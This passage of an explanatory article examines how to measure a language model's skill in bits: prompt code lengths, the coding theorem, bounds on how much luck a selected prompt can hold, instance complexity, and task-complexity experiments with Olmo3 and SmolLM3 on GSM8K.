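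Ordinary programs can have many more equivalent versions. If a programmer makes 20 independent choices between two equally good names or orderings, there are $2^{20}$ versions of the same program. If all are equally likely, the code for any one version is 20 bits longer than the success rate implies.

With a verifier, we can estimate the model's success rate directly by sampling answers and checking them, but seeing a one-in-a-million success is likely to take millions of samples. When success is that rare, we can use a known solution to bound the rate. The model's chance of success is at least its chance of writing that solution, so the negative log of its success rate is at most the solution's code length.

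Random padding, as in Pass's example of the Erdős proof, also distorts the score. If the padding is 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt that supplies them gains nearly 332 bits in value.

Pass replies that the measure correctly values the text it is given, so the remedy is to choose a better target. For a word problem, the target can be the final number rather than a full solution. For a proof or a program, it can be a verifier's verdict. The model writes the proof in its reasoning, the verifier reads it, and the target is the single word "accept". Random padding then adds nothing to the target, and any correct proof counts.

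The measure then depends only on the logarithm of the number of tokens needed to reach the first accepted proof. At any stopping point, the probability of "accept" is either one or zero, so the answer takes either zero bits or infinitely many. If a hint reduces the median number of tokens needed from 64,000 to 1,000, it is worth 6 bits.

If a model proves the theorem in 40 per cent of its runs, the median is infinite, because more than half the runs never reach an accepted proof. Yet a 40 per cent success rate on a hard theorem would be impressive, and a definition of skill ought to recognise it. Pass's definition allows other percentiles, and the 20th would be finite here. Achille and Soatto's search cost is finite whenever there is any chance of success.

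Where there is no verifier, Pass suggests having another language model rewrite the target while keeping its meaning. The rewriting should preserve useful ideas but not random padding. Pass leaves testing this to later work. The second model might repair a faulty proof while rewriting it, and the measurement would then include the second model's skill too.

### Adding up all the programs

Counting every correct proof instead of one resembles an argument about Kolmogorov complexity itself. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues that a function with many short programs is simpler than a function with only one of the same length. Soares replaces the length of the shortest program with a sum over all the programs that compute the function:

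$$-\log_2 \sum_{r} 2^{-\ell(r)}$$

If two such programs are 17 bits each, the sum is $2 \times 2^{-17} = 2^{-16}$, so together they count as one 16-bit program. Similarly, 256 programs of equal length count as one program eight bits shorter.

The argument for using an answer's probability instead of its shortest description is that programs contain arbitrary choices. A program that draws a three-dimensional room has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, such as the centre or a corner. Specifying the choice makes each program longer and therefore less probable, but if every choice works equally well, there are more programs whose probabilities can be added, and the two effects cancel out.

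The sum can also favour a different prediction from that of the shortest program. Suppose one 4-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0, and three 5-bit programs predict 1. The sums are $2/32$ for 0 and $3/32$ for 1, so *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that counts every program but gives shorter ones more weight, would favour 1.

For finite strings, though, the sum and the shortest program can't be far apart on a universal machine. The *coding theorem*, which Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* credits to Levin in 1974, states that

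$$K(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{r:\,U(r)=x} 2^{-\ell(r)} + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is an error that stays below a fixed constant for all strings. The machine must be *prefix-free*, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another.

One direction is easy. The sum includes the shortest program, so it is at least $2^{-K(x)}$, and the complexity based on the sum is never higher than $K(x)$. The harder direction is to show that a string with many long programs must also have a short one. *The Coding Theorem* (2025) proves this by constructing the short program:

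1. Run all programs in parallel, a step at a time. Whenever one halts, add its weight $2^{-\ell(r)}$ to a running total for the string it printed.
2. Each time a string's total passes a new power of one half, say $2^{-k}$, give the string an unused codeword of about $k$ bits. The weights of all programs add up to at most one, which guarantees that the codewords never run out.
3. To recover a string from its codeword, run the same procedure again until it assigns that codeword, then print the string.

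The short program consists of this procedure and the codeword. The procedure is the same for every string, so its length goes into the constant.

Soares added a note acknowledging this result after readers pointed it out, but maintained that a bounded difference can still be large. If the constant is 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could have up to 1,024 times the weight of the best single program. A 10-bit difference also matters for prompts, since it is a sixth of the 60-bit request in the worked example.

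### Does the theorem carry over to prompts?

For the random-number programs at the start of this section, the length of the shortest program matches the total probability even more closely than in the coding theorem. All the programs for one answer lie in a single interval, so the shortest program's length is within two bits of the negative base-2 logarithm of the total probability. Pass describes this as the version of the coding theorem for a fixed model.

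The match between probability and shortest description no longer holds when several answers are acceptable. If there are 1,000 correct proofs, each has its own interval of width $2^{-30}$. If no two of these intervals are adjacent, the shortest program that lands in any of them has 30 or 31 binary digits, but the proofs' total probability corresponds to about 20 bits, a gap of about 10 bits. With a million such proofs, the gap would be about 20 bits.

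When the prompt is the program, a high total probability does not guarantee a short prompt, even for a single answer. Suppose a model with greedy decoding writes the same text in response to 1,024 different requests of 70 bits each, and no shorter request works. Summing over these requests gives the text a probability of 2^-60, which corresponds to 60 bits. On a universal machine, the coding theorem would guarantee a program of 60 bits plus a constant. The equivalent for a language model would be a prompt that makes it simulate its own responses to enormous numbers of other prompts, keep a total for each output, and assign the codewords, all within its context window. There is no reason to expect an ordinary model to have such a prompt, and even if one existed, it would probably be far longer than 70 bits.

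The sum and the length of the shortest prompt are therefore separate measurements. If $2^{40}$ different 70-bit requests worked instead of 1,024, the sum would give 30 bits, but the shortest prompt would still be 70 bits long. Drawing requests at random according to the code's probabilities would then find a working one about once in a billion attempts. With only one working request, it would take about $2^{70}$ attempts, or about a trillion times as many.

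## Yes-or-no questions: when any prompt can hold the answer

The proofs and programs in the earlier examples take hundreds or thousands of bits, but many language-model tests require only a one-word answer. The answer to "Is $2^{67}-1$ prime?" is no, and the prompt "say no" gets that answer from any model that follows simple instructions. When the answer is yes, "say yes" works. For every yes-or-no question, one of these two prompts produces the right answer, even if nobody yet knows which one, as with whether it will rain in Lisbon on 1 March 2050.

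A code for just these two prompts needs one bit. If a short working prompt is enough to show skill, every model that follows instructions counts as able to answer every yes-or-no question. On the looser reading, the model doesn't even need to follow instructions, because the program that corrects its output can print the answer. Comparing the total with $K(z \mid q)$ doesn't help, because that baseline is also about one bit. No model can save more than about a bit, so the comparison can't distinguish an expert from random guessing.

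Slightly longer answers have the same problem. Specifying one of four options takes two bits. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each takes $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, no matter how hard the problem is.

A stricter threshold can't fix this. To exclude a prompt that gives away a three-digit answer, the threshold would have to be around ten bits, and a useful instruction takes more than that. The request for software in the first worked example took 60 bits. A threshold of zero would allow only the empty prompt, so it would miss any skill that a model has but doesn't show unprompted.

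The first section's counting argument, that long answers far outnumber short prompts, cannot rule out a prompt that holds the answer to a yes-or-no question. Lijia Yu and colleagues prove a version of it in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* for prompts shorter than the answer by a suitable fixed factor. For a one-token answer, only the empty prompt is that short.

### Choosing the prompt before the question

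The mistake is in the order of choice. These two statements differ only in which comes first, the question $q$ or the prompt $p$:

$$\forall q\ \exists p:\ M(p,q) \text{ is correct} \qquad\qquad \exists p\ \forall q:\ M(p,q) \text{ is correct}$$

The statement on the left is that every question has some prompt that works, which is true of any obedient model. The statement on the right is that a single prompt works for every question. Only someone who picks the prompt after seeing the question can put the answer in it.

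Choosing one prompt in advance and using it for many questions solves this problem. The prompt "say yes" then scores 50 per cent on 1,000 questions with as many yeses as noes. Yu and colleagues point out that using one prompt for a whole task is already standard practice, for example with the theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover. The first section divided a prompt's bits across a class of problems to keep the number counted for each problem reasonable. When answers are short, the test is meaningless unless the questions share a prompt.

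Using one prompt for all 1,000 questions doesn't stop its writer from including the answers if they know the questions, because a 1,000-bit prompt can list every answer. A 100-bit prompt can list 100 answers and leave the model to guess the rest, for an average score of 55 per cent. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the luckiest guesses can raise the score further.

### How much luck a prompt can hold

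Suppose a model only guesses. With any fixed prompt, it has an even chance of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, independently of the others. Somebody who knows the answers tries all $2^b$ prompts of $b$ bits and keeps the one with the highest score. How high can we expect that score to be?

Let $X_i$ be the score of prompt $i$ minus one half. We first need a limit on how far one prompt's score strays from its average. A variable with mean zero is *σ-sub-Gaussian* if $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2}$ for every $s$, which makes large values rare, as a bell curve does. *Lecture Notes* (2019) states that a variable confined to an interval of length 1 is ½-sub-Gaussian after subtracting its mean, and that averaging $n$ independent variables of this kind divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$. Each $X_i$ therefore has $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

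The next step limits the largest of $N$ such variables. The proof in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) amounts to the following chain, for any $s > 0$:

$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{s \max_i X_i}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{sX_i}\bigr] \;\le\; N e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest term is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives

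$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] \le \frac{\ln N}{s} + \frac{\sigma^2 s}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. Substituting $N = 2^b$ and $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt{n})$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2}{2n}}$$

The derivation doesn't require the prompts to be independent of one another, so it doesn't matter if many of them produce similar answers. For $b = 100$, the limit is about 69 per cent on 1,000 questions and 56 per cent on 10,000. Here are some other cases:

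| Prompt length in bits | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 52% |
| 60 | 96% | 64% | 55% |
| 100 | no limit | 69% | 56% |
| 332 | no limit | 84% | 61% |
| 3,000 | no limit | no limit | 82% |

(332 bits is the cost of 20 arbitrary tokens, and 3,000 was the illustrative cost of three solved examples.)

The bound holds even for a perfect search, which nobody could carry out over $2^{100}$ prompts. Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard in general. But the bound isn't loose. If the $2^{100}$ prompts produced independent guesses on 1,000 questions, the best would score about 68 per cent on average, and the chance that any of them exceeds 69.2 per cent is at most 1 in 100.

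If somebody could have picked the best of all 100-bit prompts, a score of 65 per cent on 1,000 questions is therefore no evidence of skill, while 90 per cent is strong evidence. The calculation assumes that yes and no are equally common. If 70 per cent of the correct answers are yes, the prompt "say yes" already scores 70 per cent, and selecting the best prompt raises the score further. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, so ten rewordings of one question count as a single question.

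The bonus from picking the best prompt disappears on new questions. A guesser whose best prompt scored 68 per cent on the first set will score about 50 per cent on the next, so the simplest protection is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another.

### Counting the prompts somebody might have chosen

If someone tried only 200 prompts and wrote them all before seeing any scores, we can use $N = 200$ instead of allowing for $2^{100}$ prompts, and the limit for 1,000 questions falls to 55 per cent. But people usually look at the scores and then write new prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the simple correction fails in that case, because the list of things to test depends on the data.

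Their remedy is to count every result that could have influenced the choice. If everything an analyst learns from the test set fits in $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ different things the analyst could do next. One of their methods therefore answers only yes-or-no questions about the test set, such as whether a score is above 80 per cent. After 20 such answers, a person who follows a fixed procedure can end up with at most $2^{20}$ different prompts. A guesser's best score on 1,000 questions is then at most 58 per cent on average, even if the prompts are thousands of tokens long.

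*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) generalises the idea by bounding the bias from selection in terms of how much information about the data the selection uses. A long manual written before the questions existed uses none, so it gets no bonus from selection. When we don't know how someone arrived at a prompt, its length is a safe stand-in for that information.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested real prompts on a yes-or-no task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether online comments were hate speech. A search program repeatedly edited the prompt, and in some runs it aimed for a short description as well as accuracy. They measured the prompt's length using a language model's probabilities after a brief description of the task. In bits, the results were:

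| Prompt | Length in bits | Error during selection | Error on test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 39 | 17.5% | 14.5% |
| Selected for accuracy and length: "Is this hate speech?" | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Selected for accuracy alone | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% |

The last prompt, a long sentence that listed race, religion and other characteristics, scored best during selection but did worse than the four-word question on the test comments. We would expect this if selection had inflated its score, although a difference of three percentage points on one dataset could also be chance.

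The four-word prompt was scored on 160 comments during selection. If the labels were evenly split, a guesser with a 25-bit prompt could average at most 73 per cent on that many comments, so luck doesn't explain the model's 87 per cent. For the 120-bit prompt, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and can't rule out luck, even though the test comments show that the model wasn't guessing. Madras and colleagues also used the selection data alone to calculate an upper limit on the four-word prompt's error rate. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit was 46.8 per cent, far above the 11.2 per cent they measured.

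### When results on a finite task carry over

Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about any fixed transformer, not just one that guesses. They draw $N$ question-and-answer pairs independently from some distribution, and count a prompt as successful on a pair if the model gives the correct answer at least a certain probability. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt of up to $L$ tokens has a success rate on the sample that differs from its success rate on the whole distribution by at most

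$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 195,000 questions. The selection argument above gives the same kind of formula, but the constant in its main term is four times smaller. The required number of questions depends on the square of that constant, so about 11,500 questions are enough to keep the average bonus below 10 points.

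They also prove that the dependence on length is unavoidable in the worst case. If $L$ is at least $N(2-\ln\varepsilon)/\ln T$, there is a transformer and a distribution for which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, some prompt of length $L$ has a gap of at least $1-\varepsilon$. With 1,000 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 574 tokens are enough.

The proof constructs a special transformer for a finite population of more than $N/\varepsilon$ questions and assigns a separate prompt to every possible sample of $N$ questions. Given one of these prompts, the transformer answers the questions in that sample correctly and all the others incorrectly, so the prompt in effect just identifies a set of answers.

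Yu and colleagues conclude that a large number of questions relative to the prompt's length is both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every transformer and every distribution. A 5,000-token manual that works on 100 questions may well work on the next 100, but the first 100 successes don't guarantee it.

The paper describes this as the first result on generalisation for prompting, but *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) had already derived bounds for prompts used in image classification. Madras and colleagues report that, with plenty of data, those bounds were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

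### Very long prompts and identical answers

A long prompt can also leave the question with almost no influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues prove this for any transformer, when two questions have the same length and end in the same token, and the answer is longer than either. If a prompt longer than $cn^d$ makes the model likely to give that answer to one question, the same prompt makes it almost equally likely to give that answer to the other. Here $n$ is the answer's length, and the constants $c$ and $d > 1$ depend on the transformer.

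The reason is *attention*, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens. Attention takes a weighted average, and in a fixed transformer no token's weight can exceed another's by more than a fixed factor. So as the prompt grows, the question's share of the average shrinks towards zero. The last token has to match because the model also carries that token's information forward directly, outside the average.

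As stated, the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, since "yes" is shorter than the question. But the lemma behind it has no such condition, and it bounds the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by a constant times the question's length divided by the prompt's length. Most questions end in a question mark, so for any fixed question length, a long enough prompt makes the model give nearly the same probabilities of yes and no for all of them.

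With many questions, the code length can be large. If $N$ questions have the same length and last token but different answers, each longer than its question, then with a long enough prompt the average code length of the correct answers is at least about $\log_2 N$ bits. A model that ignored the question and gave all $N$ answers equal probability would achieve $\log_2 N$ bits.

The constants may be too large for this to matter in practice. If attention scores can range from −10 to 10, one token can have as much weight as $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) others combined. The prompt needed to outweigh the question could then be much longer than any model's context window.

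A small experiment in the same paper found a milder effect. For each of 90 AIME problems, Yu and colleagues compressed the solution into a hint about a tenth as long. They gave four open models either the hint for the problem at hand or one long prompt with all 90 hints. The models solved these numbers of problems on the first attempt:

| Model | No hint | The problem's own hint | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|
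| Qwen-7B | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 84 | 77 |

Every model did worse with the long prompt than with the single hint, and in one failure the model applied a method from a different problem's hint. But the long prompt still worked much better than no hint, so the models were far from giving every problem the same answer.

The prompt with all 90 hints is also a single prompt for many questions, but it would be wrong to credit the models with everything they solved using it, because even at 100 bits a hint, the prompt takes 9,000 bits, ten times as many as a list of the 90 final answers.

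### Programs that may decline to answer

Asking about many questions at once doesn't measure the difficulty of any particular one. In theoretical computer science, *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) defines how hard a single yes-or-no question is. Any algorithm can include a table of answers to finitely many questions, which makes each of those questions easy. The definition avoids this problem by counting the size of the program and restricting what it may do on other questions. The journal version is Orponen, Ko and colleagues' *Instance complexity* (1994).

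Let $A$ be the set of questions whose answer is yes. A program may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and it is *consistent* with $A$ if its yeses and noes are never wrong. The instance complexity of a question $x$ with time limit $t$ is

$$ic^t(x : A) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ is consistent with } A,\ \text{runs within } t,\ \text{and decides } x\,\}$$

The program must stay within the time limit on every question, not only on $x$.

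For the question of whether a number is prime, "always answer no" is right about $2^{67}-1$ but wrong about 7, so it doesn't qualify. "Answer no to even numbers above 2, and otherwise decline" does qualify. This very short rule decides half of all numbers, but not $2^{67}-1$, which is odd. One program that does decide it is "answer no to $2^{67}-1$ and decline everything else", but that program has to contain a description of the number.

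That kind of special case is always available, so a question's instance complexity is at most its own time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant, with a slightly looser time limit. For a typical 200-digit number, the special case takes about 664 bits. Specifying the one-bit answer now takes as many bits as identifying the question, unless a shorter rule covers that question.

Ko and colleagues prove that a class of questions has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when some polynomial time limit keeps the instance complexity of all its questions below one constant. If such an algorithm exists, its length provides the constant. Conversely, if such a constant exists, only finitely many programs are shorter than it, so we can run all the consistent ones and use any definite answer. At least one program gives a definite answer, and their answers can't conflict because none is ever wrong.

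Questions at the other extreme have no rule much shorter than the special case. The original conjecture was that every sufficiently difficult class contains infinitely many such questions. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved it for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* refuted a version without time limits. *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) introduces a version of instance complexity for quantum computers.

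For a language model, the corresponding measure would be the length of the shortest prompt with which the model answers this question correctly and never gives a wrong answer to any other question in the class. This rules out "Say yes", but also nearly every useful prompt. Suppose a 60-bit prompt gets 9,900 of 10,000 questions right and 100 wrong. It doesn't count, because it isn't consistent. We could make it consistent by telling the model to decline those 100 questions, but specifying which 100 takes about 803 bits.

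A special-case prompt would be far shorter. Picking out one question from a known list of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, plus the instruction to answer it and decline the rest. Every question on the list would therefore have low complexity for any model that can follow this instruction, even if it can't answer anything else. Instance complexity protects against answers hidden in the prompt only when the class of questions is so large that naming one takes more bits than a useful prompt.

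We could tolerate a few errors, but it matters how we count them. If we allow errors on 1 per cent of all questions, a prompt can tell the model to answer "yes" whenever a number ends in 27 and decline the rest. That rule is wrong on at most 1 per cent of the class, and specifying the two digits takes only about 6.6 bits. A better limit would be on the error rate among the questions the model answers. The rule would then fail unless the correct answer was "yes" for nearly all numbers ending in 27.

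With that change, a prompt has two scores, the share of questions it answers and the share of those answers that are right. These scores are useful for a model that makes mistakes, but they describe its performance on a class of questions. For a single question, a prompt can still score perfectly by answering only that one, and the only safeguard is the extra length the prompt needs to identify the question.

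### Asking for the working

The other way to test a single question is to require a longer answer. If a model answers that $2^{67}-1$ isn't prime, we can also require a factor, which anyone can check by division. The prompt "Say no" is then useless. However, the smaller factor, 193,707,721, takes only 28 bits to write, so a short prompt can still contain it. The required answer has to be longer than a useful prompt, as a 1,024-bit factor of RSA-2048 would be.

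When the working is long enough, we can let someone choose the prompt after seeing the question, because a 60-bit hint can't contain a proof that takes 2,400 bits to describe. The AIME hints, which are about a tenth as long as the solution, are an intermediate case because they give the main idea but leave the model to carry out the steps. These hints are much longer than the final three-digit answer, so if a scorer checks only that answer, the bit count shows no skill. If the scorer checks the whole solution, the model can get credit for the steps the hint left out.

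There is also a limit on how much a short prompt can change a long answer. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, its effect on the average code length per token eventually becomes negligible. This average assumes that all earlier tokens are correct. A short prompt can still matter by helping the model start correctly, and a small change per token can add up over a long proof. The result also requires answers that are long enough for the particular transformer, and the theorem gives no practical figure for that length.

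Requiring a model to show its working changes the skill being tested. A person may recognise a correct chess move without being able to justify it, and the same could be true of a model. A "yes" may also need a very different amount of working from a "no". Running a program until it stops shows that it halts, but for some programs that never halt, a given formal system contains no proof that they don't.

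Many ordinary judgements come with no working that a verifier could check. A model can explain why it classified a comment as hate speech, but the explanation can be persuasive even when the label is wrong. For such tasks, running a fixed prompt on a large set of new questions remains the better test.

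## Grade-school mathematics: the shortest program that reaches a score

The score a fixed prompt gets on many new questions doesn't show how much the model contributed. To measure that, we can compare the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help to the shortest that reaches it without. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Pass used to test hints, needs only simple arithmetic, but solving the problems also requires understanding English and knowing that a dozen is twelve and a week has seven days. A language model's weights could supply most of that.

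*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, turns this comparison into a definition and measures part of it on real models.

### From one answer to a whole task

A *task* $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S(x, y)$ that scores output $y$ for input $x$. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over problems drawn from $p$:

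$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\ell(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program can also read a model's weights $\theta$, the same minimum is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The difference between the two is the information that the model holds about the task at that score:

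$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the shortest program that scores 80 per cent is 50 million bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it. The model then contains 49,995,000 bits of information about the task at that score.

The two-part count added the bits needed to correct each solution. Task complexity leaves them out, because the program has to produce every answer itself and the target score determines how many mistakes are acceptable. Besides prompting the model, the program can edit its weights or train it further before answering, so the measure covers skills that no user could bring out by prompting alone.

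Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the special case of task complexity in which the task has a single empty input and only one string scores 1, so task complexity is also uncomputable. Raising the target score never lowers the task complexity. As with the two-part count, access to the weights can't raise the complexity by more than a constant or lower it by more than about $K(\theta)$.

### Three kinds of short program

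Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs, ran them on test problems, and recorded each one's length and score. Each program is a Python script plus a data file, and both count towards its length.

The first kind contains a compressed prompt, which the script decompresses with the model and puts in front of every problem. Some prompts consist only of solved examples, while others also explain the task. The compressed prompt takes as many bits as the prompt's code length under the model, and the script adds 3,704 bits.

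Another kind contains compressed training examples. The script decompresses a first batch, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, and so on. When the data runs out, the trained model answers the test problems. Examples take fewer bits as the model gets better at predicting them. (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) starts from the same running total and subtracts the bits that stay unpredictable after training.)

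The remaining programs contain a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its thinnest adapter has only 8,192, which take 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. A variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them.

For comparison, they also tested the model without a prompt, and programs that contain a new value for every weight in the model.

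### The curve for Olmo3-7B

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olmo 3* and release the data and intermediate versions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version from the end of the first stage of training, before the later stages that concentrate on mathematics, code and instructions. They call this the pre-trained model.

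They plotted each program's length against its score on GSM8K, then removed every program for which another was better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining programs form a *Pareto curve*. The shortest are prompts, which bring modest gains. Programs with training examples do better but are longer, and those with adapters are the longest. The best score is 67.6 per cent, reached by a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. The best score at 100,000 bits is far lower.

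The same methods applied to an untrained network, with random weights, never scored above 1.1 per cent.

### Results for three models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement with Olmo3-32B and with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model from Hugging Face. They also added two tasks. One is translation from English to French, scored by BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. The other is IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase". These are the main results for the pre-trained models:

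| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

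With no prompt, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation.

Python code probably makes up most of each of the two shortest programs. The shortest programs on these curves mostly use prompts. If these two do as well, subtracting the 3,704-bit script leaves about 650 bits for the mathematics prompt and about 290 bits for the translation prompt.

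The 4,358-bit program is also too short to contain the answers it gets right. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. At about 10 bits per answer, a list covering 72.2 per cent of them would take around 9,500 bits. The 1.2-million-bit program has room for the whole list about 90 times over, so the safeguard there is that its contents came from training problems. (Choosing the best of several dozen programs by their test scores could still add up to about four points on average, by the selection bound in the previous section.)

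Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent takes a program about 275 times as long. Whether the pre-trained model "has" the skill therefore depends on the score we require and the program length we allow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose either number, so they report the whole curve. That avoids an arbitrary threshold, but two models' curves can cross. If one model reaches 70 per cent with 4,000 bits but never reaches 80, and another takes a million bits to reach 70 per cent but can reach 85, neither is more skilled at every target score.

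### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in 2023, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions well. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users.

Other researchers had supported the hypothesis by showing that adapting a model takes few examples, few changed parameters, or only a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat these as three ways of finding a short program. Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, any good program must be long without the model but can be short with it. They regard their results as evidence for this, since adaptation takes at most megabytes in most of their experiments, while pre-training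 used terabytes of text.

The new version answers some earlier criticism. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that performance keeps rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, so a handful of examples doesn't capture all the gains from training. Under the new definition, a short program can still reach a good score even if the best possible score takes far more data.

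*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues) counts knowledge as superficial only if training the model's last layer is enough to bring it out, and concludes that mathematical reasoning needs more than that. On Olmo3-7B, however, training only the last layer gave programs that were long and inaccurate compared with the others. Training the last layer is therefore a poor way to find a short program, and its failure doesn't show that none exists.

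### What the count leaves out

The reference machine is Python with all its libraries. A program can load a model, train it or attach an adapter in a few lines, because the thousands of lines of library code behind those commands don't count toward its length. The invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice to a constant, but for everyday languages that constant is probably larger than the whole 4,358-bit program. Changing the language might therefore erase a difference between 4,000 and 8,000 bits, though not one between kilobytes and gigabytes.

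Someone could also publish a library that contains the solution. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and say they avoided it. The most specialised library they used, gptzip, compresses text with language models. Even if nobody cheats, programs that use a new training technique have to include its code until somebody packages it as a library, and then they all become shorter. Comparisons over time would need a fixed set of library versions.

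The definition also ignores running time, so a program may train a model with 7 billion parameters before it answers its first question. Levin complexity would add the logarithm of the running time, but for training on 100 million tokens this is only about 62 bits. Such training takes roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The researchers ran all these programs, so they are feasible in practice, unlike trial division on RSA-2048.

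The work of finding a program doesn't count toward its length either. The mathematics adapters were trained on 395,000 examples, but a program needs to include only the finished adapter. IFEval had no training set, so the researchers had the reasoning version of Olmo3-32B write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones, about 37,000 after removing duplicates. An adapter trained on those answers may contain some of the stronger model's skill. That is legitimate when the question is whether a short program exists, but we learn little from it about how easily someone without the stronger model could have found one.

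### How loose the upper bounds are

The longest program in the table is probably far longer than it has to be. Fifty billion bits is about the size of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains a new value for every weight. But those values came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program could instead contain the dataset and the training script, and recompute the weights before answering. It would be about 1,700 times shorter and should score the same, apart from small numerical differences between training runs.

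Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this comparison when they criticise a method that compresses weight changes to one bit per parameter, pointing out that the dataset is much smaller than the compressed changes. The same argument applies to their own 6.2-gigabyte program, so its size reflects how they stored the result of training. A few megabytes would probably be enough to reach the same score.

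The adapters, too, may contain much less information than their length suggests. The task-complexity experiments count 16 bits for each parameter of an ordinary LoRA adapter, but *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that a parameter could store at most just over a fifth of that. The paper also found that adapters on a small model's feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much per parameter as adapters of nearly equal size on its attention layers, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how much an adapter holds.

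The way the training solutions are written can matter even more. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K with solutions in 14 different styles. For each style, they looked for the smallest adapter with which the model reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems:

| Style of solution | Adapter parameters needed |
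|---|---|
| Final answer only | 5.2 billion |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 million |
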